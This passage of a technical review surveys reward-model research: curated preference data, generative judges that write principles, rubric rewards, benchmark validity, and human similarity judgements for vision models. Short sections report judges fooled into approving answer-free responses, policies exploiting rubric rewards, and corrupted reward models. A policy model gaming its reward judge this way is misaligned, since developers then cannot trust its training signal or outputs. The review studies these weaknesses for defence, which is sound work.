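The gains were largest where ordinary preference data was scarce and answers could be checked. They were small on chatbot users' votes even with 7,000 pairs.

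### Twenty-six million curated pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the reward models that Puri and Prakash later corrupted. They thought poor data was limiting open reward models. Of the 20 top-scoring models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, a language model described each pair, including what a user would want from the answer and how controversial the choice was. Human annotators then checked a small set of pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and run code, and they could consult language models but had to make the decision themselves.

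The researchers trained a reward model, tested it on the human-checked pairs and looked for unlabelled pairs similar to the ones it found difficult. If $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct choice, the number of similar pairs they retrieved was

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A mistake therefore added eight new pairs, a correct but hesitant answer ($p = 0.6$) added four, and a correct and confident one ($p = 0.9$) added one. Several language models labelled these pairs by vote, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

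The second stage used no further human labour. The researchers trained another reward model only on the human-checked pairs. They kept an existing label if this model agreed with it and so did either the language models or the best reward model so far.

In experiments on the first round, filtering by people raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, while annotators with the full procedure and tools improved it by 3.2. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on the initial model.

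The table compares the resulting models with an earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model and with GPT-4o as a judge. RM-Bench tests whether a model can ignore style, and JudgeBench uses difficult questions with correct answers.

| Model | RewardBench 2 | Chatbot users' votes (PPE) | Correctness (PPE) | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | 76.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
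| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 1.7B | 68.3 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 78.7 | 72.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 78.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 84.1 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 |

On chatbot users' votes, the Llama-based Skywork model reached 77.3%, while the much larger WorldPM model reached 68.9% after fine-tuning, scored with the style correction. This suggests that disagreement among raters was not what held WorldPM back, because it would have limited any model tested on the same votes. Subjective preferences can therefore be learned from more data, if it is the right data. Part of the gain may come from similarity between the public datasets and the test, which would make this less of a success at generalisation.

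The base model still mattered after training on 26 million preference pairs. The Llama-based and Qwen-based 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same data but scored 6.7 points apart on users' votes.

The researchers also reversed the labels of the 14 million discarded pairs and added them back. The resulting experimental model scored 86.5 on RewardBench 2, which they take to mean that the original labels were mostly wrong. But a filter that relies on agreement between models could also remove pairs on which a minority of people have a legitimately different taste, and benchmarks built around a consensus answer wouldn't reveal the loss.

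### A reward model that writes before it scores

A generative reward model writes its judgement as text. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, which the Chinese company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University built from Gemma-2-27B. Given a question and one or more responses, the model first writes principles for judging the responses to that question. For a question about a medicine, these might be accuracy, attention to side effects and plain language. It then critiques each response against the principles and scores it from 1 to 10.

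Good principles make judges more accurate, but models don't reliably write them. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write its own principles, its accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. When they kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, its accuracy rose to 77.8%. The same filtered principles raised Gemma's accuracy from 59.1% to 68.0%.

DeepSeek-GRM therefore learned to write principles as part of judging. The researchers sampled several judgements for each question, discarded the wrong ones, dropped questions on which every judgement was right, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining judgements. For some questions they revealed the best response in advance, but the model then sometimes skipped the reasoning. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 if it scored the best response strictly higher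 than all the others and −1 if it didn't. The labels came from preference datasets, so the model still learned what counts as good from existing choices.

Because the model can write different principles each time, asking it repeatedly gives different judgements. The final score for response $i$ is the sum over $k$ judgements:

$$S_i^{*} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

Adding up 32 judgements gives scores from 32 to 320 instead of 1 to 10, which allows finer distinctions. The researchers trained a second model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a judgement is correct. They used it to discard the less promising half of the judgements before adding up the rest.

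One sampled judgement scored an average of 67.9 over four benchmarks, 32 judgements scored 71.0, and 32 judgements with the filter scored 72.8. If each judgement independently had a 68% chance of being right on any two-way choice, a majority vote of 32 would be right about 98% of the time. The gain from 32 judgements without the filter was only about 3 points, which suggests that most of the errors recur from one judgement to the next, like the errors shared by members of an ensemble.

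The researchers also trained a conventional reward model from the same base model, using all the data that suited it. For the single judgement in the table, the judge always picks its most likely next token.

| Model | RewardBench | Chatbot users' votes (PPE) | Correctness (PPE) | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
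| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 with filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The conventional model was more accurate on both parts of PPE, even when DeepSeek-GRM used 32 filtered judgements, but DeepSeek-GRM was far better on RMB. The filter is a conventional reward model with a single output, so the best version of DeepSeek-GRM combines the two designs. Removing the principles lowered the single-judgement average from 69.9 to 67.5, a modest effect for the feature that distinguishes the method.

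Better data made a larger difference here than written reasoning. On the same four benchmarks, the Llama-based Skywork model, which is less than a third of the size and writes no reasoning, averages 85.9. Reasoning seems to help most when a question has a correct answer that takes work to find. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini on JudgeBench rose from 74.8% at low reasoning effort to 86.2% at high effort, compared with 80.0% for the Skywork model. On the knowledge questions alone, where thinking longer can't supply a missing fact, the Skywork model scored 76.6% and o3-mini scored 67.5%.

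The evidence is also mixed on which design generalises better. In the logic-translation tests described earlier, a generative model generalised better to unfamiliar data. But in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests judgements of long answers, conventional models generalised better than generative ones trained on the same data.

### Judges that approve of nothing

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a weakness in generative judges when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge received a question, a correct reference answer and the policy's response, and only had to check whether the response matched the reference. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of empty introduction, and the judge kept marking them as matches.

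The researchers then tested a range of judges with trivial inputs that contained no answer. The rate of false approval reached about 80% for some models. On one set of general questions, it averaged 66% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 10% for GPT-4o and under 1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Asking judges to reason first, or taking a majority vote, didn't reliably lower the rate and sometimes raised it. This matters for methods like DeepSeek-GRM that rely on both, although Zhao and colleagues tested yes-or-no judges and did not test DeepSeek-GRM itself.

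To fix this, they added 20,000 examples to an existing set of 160,000. Each new example was the opening sentence of a solution, which usually contains no substance, and was labelled as wrong. The two judges trained on the enlarged set had false approval rates near zero on the trivial inputs, none of which appeared in the new examples. The smaller judge still agreed closely with human graders. The new examples target a known weakness, but training a policy against these judges may expose a different one.

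### Written rubrics

Principles need not come from the judge. A rubric is a written list of criteria for a task, usually with weights, against which a language model grades each response. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, gives each criterion $i$ a score from 0 to 4, rescales it to $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and takes the weighted average:

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

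This makes up half of the reward. The other half consists of separate rewards for format, citations and use of the search tool.

Rubrics let people inspect and correct the standard for judging answers, but averaging the scores lets strengths make up for a serious failure. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 3, and clarity, completeness and citations have a weight of 2 each. A polished answer with a dangerous error could score 0 on accuracy and 1 on everything else, for a weighted average of 0.67. A correct but terse answer with 1 on accuracy and 0.25 on the rest would get 0.50. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies how policies exploit rubric rewards in medicine, writing, dialogue and science, and describes adding up separately scored criteria as the standard approach.

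*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that developers increasingly build rubric-like criteria into training, citing Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as examples. For chat and role-play, GLM-5's criteria include creativity and consistency over long dialogues. The survey adds that developers often only partly document these practices. All four models come from Chinese developers, so they may not represent practice at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI doesn't explain how it computes its reward signals.

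DeepSeek's published method departs furthest from conventional reward models. For tasks that a program can't check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces them with rubric-guided data and a generative judge. The judge is the policy itself, which learns to answer and to grade at the same time. DeepSeek says this gives robust scores with only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks.

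If the policy has not learned that a claim is false, however, it is unlikely to score itself lower for making it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* found only slight favouritism within model families, which is mildly reassuring, but its reward models were small, conventional and separate from the policy.

### What a benchmark score predicts

By 2024, the original RewardBench had become a poor guide for choosing among the best reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after training. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page now lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate good models, but its *RewardBench 2* page lists the successor as not saturated.

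The order has changed little on the newer benchmark, according to a comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026). The Llama-based Skywork model from 2025 (84.1) still scores higher than a Qwen judge that follows written rubrics (82.3) and two judges trained to reason (about 70 and 71). Judges that can use tools, for example to run code, don't consistently do better on other benchmarks either, according to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026).

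To test what its scores predict, *RewardBench 2* had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to questions on maths, code, factual knowledge and other subjects. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it chose was 0.87, so developers who want a reward model for choosing among finished responses can rely on the benchmark fairly well.

It predicted reinforcement learning results much less well. The researchers trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave worse policies. These had been built from a different version of the language model than the policy, or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The versions were closely related, since the policy (Tulu 3) and the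 mismatched reward models (Llama 3.1 Instruct) descend from the same pretrained Llama model.

The researchers advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. They measured policies by their scores on nine standard tasks, so the results don't show whether people would prefer the policies' answers.

Ma and colleagues report weaker correlations for personal preferences. Their benchmark's rankings had a correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with between 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks. General scores can also hide specific faults, as they did with the reward models that Puri and Prakash corrupted. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) argues that they can hide social bias too.

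Newer benchmarks cover tasks that RewardBench 2 leaves out. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) presents a benchmark for agents that use tools over many steps. The reward model must judge whether the agent kept to a sensible plan, recovered from errors and refused when it should. The paper also cites earlier work in which many reward models became substantially less accurate as inputs grew longer.

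### Discarding doubtful rewards

A benchmark score measures a reward model's average performance, but during training a developer also needs to know which of the model's individual scores to trust. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, look for this information in the reward model's hidden state. Their benchmark, MRMBench, tests whether a simple classifier can read six qualities from that state: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. No reward model they tested ranked near the top on all six.

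They trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a policy. For every quality, the correlation between the classifier's accuracy and the policy's results was above 0.8. This is a narrower test than the one with PPO in *RewardBench 2*, because all ten reward models came from two Llama models and one data collection, which also supplied the policy's training data.

To judge individual scores, the researchers grouped labelled examples by quality and calculated the centre $c$ of each group. For a new response with hidden state $h$, they measured the distance to the nearest centre:

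$$d_{\min} = \min_c \lVert h - c \rVert$$

A large distance suggests that the response resembles none of the labelled examples, so they left it out of that training step. The resulting policy beat the starting policy in 62.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with about 57% for ordinary PPO. Discarding the same number of responses at random gave 54.3%, so the benefit came from choosing which responses to remove by their distance.

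Unlike the energy score, this measure doesn't treat every low-scoring response as unfamiliar, but it can still miss a bad response that the network represents much like a good one. Its reliability depends on whether distances between hidden states reflect differences that matter to people. Preference training doesn't directly teach a network to arrange its representations that way.

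## Training vision models on human similarity judgements

Similarity judgements, unlike preference labels, can shape a network's representations directly, because each judgement shows which items belong close together. In the largest test of this idea, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) used people's judgements of which pictures are alike to fine-tune image models, then checked whether the models had become better at recognising things in unfamiliar conditions. The method, called AligNet, did not involve a reward model or judgements of which pictures were better.

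### The odd-one-out task

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives examples of the odd-one-out task. When shown a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both people and vision models pick the cake. When shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture. When shown lemons, a red telephone box and a gazelle, people disagree.

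Picking the odd one out is the same as picking the two pictures that are most alike, so a model's choice follows from its representations. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors for two pictures, their similarity $S_{ij}$ is the dot product of the vectors. The three similarities in a triplet then become probabilities:

$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ are most alike}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

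Suppose the similarity is 3 for the hammer and the saw, and 1 for each of them with the banana. The probability of being the odd one out is then about 0.79 for the banana and 0.11 each for the hammer and the saw. With two options instead of three, this would be the Bradley–Terry formula.

### From 1,854 pictures to ten million triplets

The human judgements come from THINGS, which contains 4.7 million odd-one-out choices made by 12,340 people. It covers 1,854 objects, with one picture of each. Lampinen and Greff say that powerful vision models fine-tuned directly on these choices immediately overfit to so few pictures and forget many of their earlier skills. AligNet avoids this by using the human judgements to train a teacher model, which then labels a much larger set of pictures.

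The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions. The researchers froze it and trained only a linear map on top:

$$x' = Wx + b$$

A penalty keeps $W$ close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which would scale all distances equally and leave the objects' relative positions unchanged. The map can therefore move broad groups of objects without disrupting the finer distinctions the model had already learned.

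The 4.7 million choices cover less than 0.5% of the possible triplets, and a single choice, like a single preference label, doesn't show how much people disagree about a triplet. The researchers first fitted a statistical model to all the choices to estimate the probability that people would make each choice in a triplet, then trained the teacher to match these probabilities.

They then turned to ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs. They sorted the photographs into 500 clusters according to the teacher's representations and drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave each triplet three probabilities. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned other vision models, the students, to reproduce them. For one triplet, the loss is

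$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} p \log \frac{p}{q} + \lambda\, \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{start}} \rVert^2$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's probability for a pair and $q$ is the student's. The first term is zero when $p$ and $q$ match. The second penalises changes to the student's weights, $\theta$, much like one of the restraints Le and colleagues tried on reward models.

The study's preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), reports tests of direct fine-tuning on THINGS with two models and many settings. The fine-tuning almost always made the models worse at classifying ImageNet pictures from one example per class. It also produced less agreement with the THINGS judgements than AligNet did.

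The number of pictures may be only part of the explanation. AligNet kept most of its benefit when the researchers used only 1% of the ImageNet pictures, a still small set of about 13,000, or seven times as many as in THINGS. They suggest that randomly drawn triplets and all-or-nothing labels may also make direct fine-tuning less effective.

### Agreement with people

The linear map raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, where the noise ceiling is 66.67%. The students did about as well as the teacher, although they had started much lower.

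THINGS mostly contains triplets of unrelated objects. To test other kinds of distinction, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a dataset called Levels from 473 people. Five people judged each triplet, and a model is correct if it makes the same choice as the majority. The table shows the range across five student models of the same size. The "People" column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

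| Triplets in Levels | People | Students before | Students after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: three different categories | 61.9% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Fine: three pictures from one category | 65.9% | 46–63% | 60–63% |
| Boundary: two from one category, one from another | 89.2% | 70–90% | 93–94% |

Coarse distinctions improved most. A system that can name hundreds of car models may still fail to represent what a car and an aeroplane have in common. In one student, lizards were originally close to plants and fruit with similar textures and backgrounds, and AligNet moved them towards other animals. Fine distinctions also improved in four of the five students, which is more surprising because THINGS contains little information about them.

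The student models score higher than people on coarse and boundary triplets. Agreement between people can be well below the noise ceiling, and a model that has learned the typical answer can predict the majority's choice better than most individuals can, so the higher scores don't mean that the models understand similarity better than people do.

AligNet also brought the models' uncertainty closer to people's. The researchers compared how evenly a model spread its probabilities over the three choices with how long people took to answer, since people tend to be slower when they are unsure. On coarse triplets, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before training and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards. But triplets that people find difficult aren't necessarily unlike the training data, so this doesn't show that the models would become less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

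*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) also found that nine AligNet models predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the original versions did (57.9% compared with 48.0%). They were also better at predicting activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area important for recognising objects.

### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether closer agreement with people made the models worse at recognition. They froze each student and trained a linear classifier on its representations. In the hardest version, the classifier saw just one labelled picture per class. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and the datasets included pictures of birds, flowers and scenes. One student's accuracy on pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its earlier value.

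The BREEDS benchmarks test a distribution shift more directly. A classifier might learn the category "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. Every student improved on all four benchmarks. The students also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that people recognise but models tend to get wrong.

Other tests gave smaller gains. Muttenthaler and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.6 points across all the models and six variants of ImageNet. SigLIP models got slightly worse on corrupted photographs and on drawings and sculptures. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained less than SigLIP on most tests, and on the ImageNet variants it gained almost nothing or lost accuracy. Larger models, however, seem to gain more. Among three models trained only to classify ImageNet pictures, accuracy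 with ten examples per class rose by 2.4 points for the smallest and 8.3 points for the largest. AligNet might therefore help large models with poorly organised representations, but be of little use to the best current ones.

### How much the human judgements contribute

In AligNet, a student learns from a stronger teacher, sees triplets chosen by clustering, and indirectly receives information about human judgements. To isolate the effect of the human judgements, the researchers repeated the process with the same teacher but without the linear map fitted to THINGS. They also tested the map alone by fitting it to each student's frozen representations. The table shows accuracy on the coarse triplets in Levels.

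| Student | Before | Teacher without human judgements | Linear map only | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (ImageNet classifier) | 36.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| DINOv1 (learned from ImageNet without labels) | 52.4% | 55.9% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 (learned from more pictures, no labels) | 57.4% | 49.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
| CapPa (learned to write captions) | 43.0% | 53.6% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
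| SigLIP (learned to match captions) | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 68.5% |

Human judgements clearly improved agreement with people, since every student scored much lower without them and DINOv2 did worse than before. But for the last three models, which had learned from much larger collections than ImageNet, the linear map gave most or all of the benefit. Such a map can only recombine information already in the representation, so these models must already have had most of the information needed for coarse distinctions. Training on similarity judgements mainly gave that information more weight, much as training on preference labels often selects among concepts that a language model already has.

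In recognition tests with one example per class, however, students that learned from the teacher without human judgements came close to AligNet's accuracy. Human judgements added a small but statistically significant benefit, improving accuracy in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the gain in these tests therefore came from the teacher and the method of passing on its knowledge.

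Drawing triplets at random gave substantially worse results than drawing them from clusters. Using ImageNet's category labels to choose them worked just as well as clustering, so the clusters don't need to come from similarity judgements. The labels are still human judgements, but about what a picture shows rather than how similar two pictures are.

The researchers did not report the same comparison for BREEDS or ImageNet-A, so it is uncertain how much human judgements contributed there. Even the original SigLIP-So400m improved on BREEDS when fine-tuned on AligNet's labels, and some students outperformed it on one benchmark. The researchers see this as a sign that the human information matters more here than the teacher's knowledge. This is suggestive, but training on clustered triplets could have a similar effect. A network trained from scratch on AligNet alone matched the pretrained students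 on two BREEDS benchmarks, but reached only about 27% on ImageNet with one example per class, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. AligNet appears to teach broad categories well, while most finer knowledge still has to come from pretraining.

A further experiment used the 200 pairs of pictures, each pair from a single category, whose similarity differed most between the two versions of ViT-B. The researchers asked 49 people to rate how similar the pictures in each pair were in meaning. Every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the AligNet version placed closer together. The other version seemed to separate pictures by style, such as colour or black and white. The researchers had asked participants to ignore such superficial features, so the result shows only that the AligNet version is closer to human judgements of similarity in meaning.

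Models may not have to be trained on people's similarity judgements to agree with them. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks to sort ImageNet pictures into as few as eight broad classes. They made the classes by taking the three directions along which an existing model's representations varied most and splitting the pictures in half along each one, giving 2 × 2 × 2 groups. These networks agreed with the THINGS judgements better than networks trained on the usual 1,000 classes and all the larger pretrained models in the comparison, including versions of CLIP and DINO.

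Eight classes defined by hand (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) also beat the usual 1,000, but classes based on raw pixels did not work, so the broad categories have to be meaningful. The learning still depends on human input, because people chose the handmade categories and CLIP learned from captions people wrote. Mehta and Bonner measured agreement with people and brain activity, not recognition under distribution shift, and they say that recognising finer categories clearly requires further learning.

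Vision models that agree more with people about coarse similarity may also be easier for people to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found this correlation, but found none between interpretability and agreement about fine distinctions.

### When similarity means layout

People can judge similarity by what a picture shows, but also by its colours, layout or number of objects. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used NIGHTS, a dataset of 20,000 triplets of computer-generated pictures. For each triplet, people saw a reference picture and chose which of two variations was more like it. The pictures in a triplet show roughly the same thing but differ in features such as pose, layout, colour and number of objects. The dataset includes only triplets on which all six to ten raters agreed.

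The researchers fine-tuned several vision models directly on these choices, using LoRA and the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\bigl(0,\; 0.05 - (d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{chosen}})\bigr)$$

Here $d_{\text{chosen}}$ is the distance between the representations of the reference and the variation that people chose, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance between those of the reference and the other variation. When the chosen variation is closer by at least 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet doesn't affect training. The Bradley–Terry loss has no such cut-off.

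The fine-tuned models did better than the originals in 35 of 36 comparisons on counting objects, 16 of 20 on segmentation (dividing a picture into labelled regions) and 27 of 36 on estimating depth. On one segmentation dataset, the share of pixels that DINO labelled correctly rose from 54.8% to 60.2%. The fine-tuned models were also better at retrieving similar pictures. A vision-language model classified new pictures more accurately when given three labelled examples retrieved by the fine-tuned models, even in unfamiliar areas such as medical images.

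However, classification of natural photographs got worse. Training on NIGHTS may contribute to this because the model learns to separate pictures of the same thing when their layouts differ, while a classifier has to ignore such differences. AligNet, which brings pictures from the same category closer together, usually improved classification. Sundaram and colleagues suspect that the gains in counting also reflect the contents of NIGHTS, since many of its triplets contain images with different numbers of objects.

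*Beginning with You* (2025) used NIGHTS at the start of a vision-language model's training instead of the end. The improvements were largest on benchmarks with objects that also appear in NIGHTS, so transfer depended partly on this overlap. The right answer for the same pictures can depend on which aspect of similarity a question names (*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, 2026) or on which other pictures are present (*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, 2026).

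Among the datasets that Sundaram and colleagues compared, judgements about layout and similar features helped more than judgements about pixel-level detail or high-level meaning. But AligNet improved recognition with judgements mostly about meaning, so how judgements are used in training probably matters as well as what they are about.

### Why moderate agreement may be worst

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predict a U-shaped relation between how closely a model's representations match people's and how well it learns from a few human-labelled examples, with the worst performance in the middle.

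Their argument treats learning as communication. A teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it closer to a cat than to a car?" Each answer carries one bit of information if both represent the known objects in the same way. If they disagree on a share $\epsilon$ of such questions, each answer carries only

$$C = 1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

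bits, so the student needs about $1/C$ times as many answers.

| Questions on which they disagree | Bits per answer | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

When 50% of the answers are reversed, they are no better than coin tosses. When 90% are reversed, the student can flip every answer and be right 90% of the time, but only if the student knows, or can learn, that most answers are reversed.

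To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. The models that agreed most with people learned best from a few examples, but the models that agreed least did better than those in the middle. The pattern was similar under distribution shift. On paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects, the five most aligned models by one measure had a mean accuracy of 61.6%, compared with 39.2% for the five closest to average alignment and 51.3% for the five least aligned. The relation held after they corrected for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and it accounted for about 20% of the variation in learning from one example per class.

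This is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears. The theory puts the lowest point at 50% disagreement, while the statistical test put it at the average level of alignment among the 491 models, which needn't be the same. Related models also clustered together. All the BEiT models, for example, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, but their success may have more to do with their training than with alignment. The relation was weaker for greyscale pictures of clothes, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which are least like the pictures used to measure alignment.

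The U shape could still help explain why studies disagree about the value of alignment. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models, longer training and other changes that usually improve classification made models agree less with people about distorted images. A model can recognise objects well without matching human perception. If the U-shaped relationship is causal, a small increase in alignment could make a poorly aligned model worse. AligNet's students moved from low or moderate agreement to high agreement, where Sucholutsky and Griffiths found the best results.

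### From pictures to language

Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that language models have a similar weakness. Learning to predict the next word mainly involves telling likely words apart and may do little to organise the broader relationships between concepts. Mehta and Bonner suggest training a language model to predict the next word's broad category instead of the word itself. Neither group tested its idea on text.

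The closest evidence comes from models that combine language and vision. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro without any similarity training, and it matched the majority human choice on 61.3% of the coarse triplets in Levels. It scored higher than all five student models did before AligNet training, but lower than all five did afterwards. Language therefore seems to supply some of the structure that the vision models lacked, so similarity training might improve a reward model built on a language model less than it improved an image classifier.

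## How judging what is good differs from judging what is there

Similarity training teaches vision models how people relate the things they see, whereas a reward model has to predict whether people approve of something. People can answer these two kinds of question differently about the same object. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference in a case where the answers should logically agree.

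### Facts and verdicts

The researchers wrote four short codes of conduct, each forbidding three features, and applied each code to 2,000 pictures or comments from existing datasets. The last two columns of the table compare how often people found a violation under two procedures. The absolute gap counts differences in either direction, while in the net gap, differences in opposite directions cancel out.

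| Setting | What the code covers | One forbidden feature | Absolute gap | Net gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Dress in an office or school | High skin exposure | About 10 points | Under 8 points |
| Meal | School meals | High sugar content | About 20 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Pet | Dogs in a block of flats | Large size | About 20 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Comment | Posts in an online forum | Obscene language | About 10 points | Under 8 points |

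For every item, 20 people who hadn't seen the rule said whether each of the three features was present. If someone marked any feature, the researchers counted this as a judgement that the item broke the rule. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict. Since the rules depend only on the features, both procedures should yield the same number of violations.

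People who judged whether a meal broke the rules found fewer violations than the fact labels implied. For 11 of the 12 features, they were also less likely to mark the feature as present, so the difference lay partly in how they read the facts. The difference was largest where the facts were debatable. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 38% of all meals, and on 63% of those where at least a fifth of the fact labels disagreed with the rest.

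Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Missing context did not fully explain the difference between factual labels and verdicts. An outfit can show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party, so a third group labelled facts after being told what the labels were about, such as whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome". A significant difference remained in all four settings. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke it, had no significant effect, and neither did the order in which people were asked for the verdict and the features.

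They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. Suppose a person thinks there is a probability $p$ that a skirt counts as short. Wrongly saying yes costs $c_{\text{yes}}$ and wrongly saying no costs $c_{\text{no}}$. Saying yes then has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{yes}}}{c_{\text{yes}} + c_{\text{no}}}$$

If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false accusation is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75. People would then call a skirt with $p = 0.6$ short when asked whether it is short, but wouldn't say it breaks a rule against short skirts. The experiments didn't test this explanation directly.

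The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on either factual labels or verdicts, and tested how well they predicted verdicts on new items. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and flagged too many items as violations in all four settings, although results for the forum comments varied a lot between training runs. On average, accuracy fell by as much as it did when 20% to 40% noise was added to the training labels, or when 50% to 95% of the data was removed. On the comments, a larger language model trained on factual labels scored 2.1 points higher than a smaller one trained on the same labels, while training the smaller one on verdicts instead raised its score by 5.5 points.

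Written rubrics for language models also build a verdict from separate criteria. If the dress code findings carry over, people who agree with every criterion might still reject the overall verdict. However, language models usually do the grading, and nobody has shown that they have the same bias towards harshness. Whether an answer breaks a rule is also a narrower question than whether it is bad. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether judging the facts first might sometimes be the better way to reach a verdict. But their models failed at predicting what people decide, which is also a reward model's task.

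### One picture, two questions

Psychologists have made closer comparisons by keeping the picture the same and changing only the question. In *Comparing perceptual and preferential decision making*, Dutilh and Rieskamp (2015) showed 43 people squares filled with 100 black and white dots. In the perceptual task, people said whether more of the dots were black or white. In the preferential task, the dots stood for marbles in an urn, where a white marble won money and a black one lost it. People chose whether to draw from that urn or from a reference urn with 50 marbles of each colour.

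Dutilh and Rieskamp fitted both tasks with the drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a noisy running total of evidence. The total drifts towards one of two boundaries, and the person responds when it reaches one. The drift rate, $v$, is how quickly evidence builds up, and the distance between the boundaries, $a$, is how cautious the person is. If the total starts halfway between the boundaries and $s$ is the amount of noise, a standard result for this model is

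$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-av/s^2}}$$

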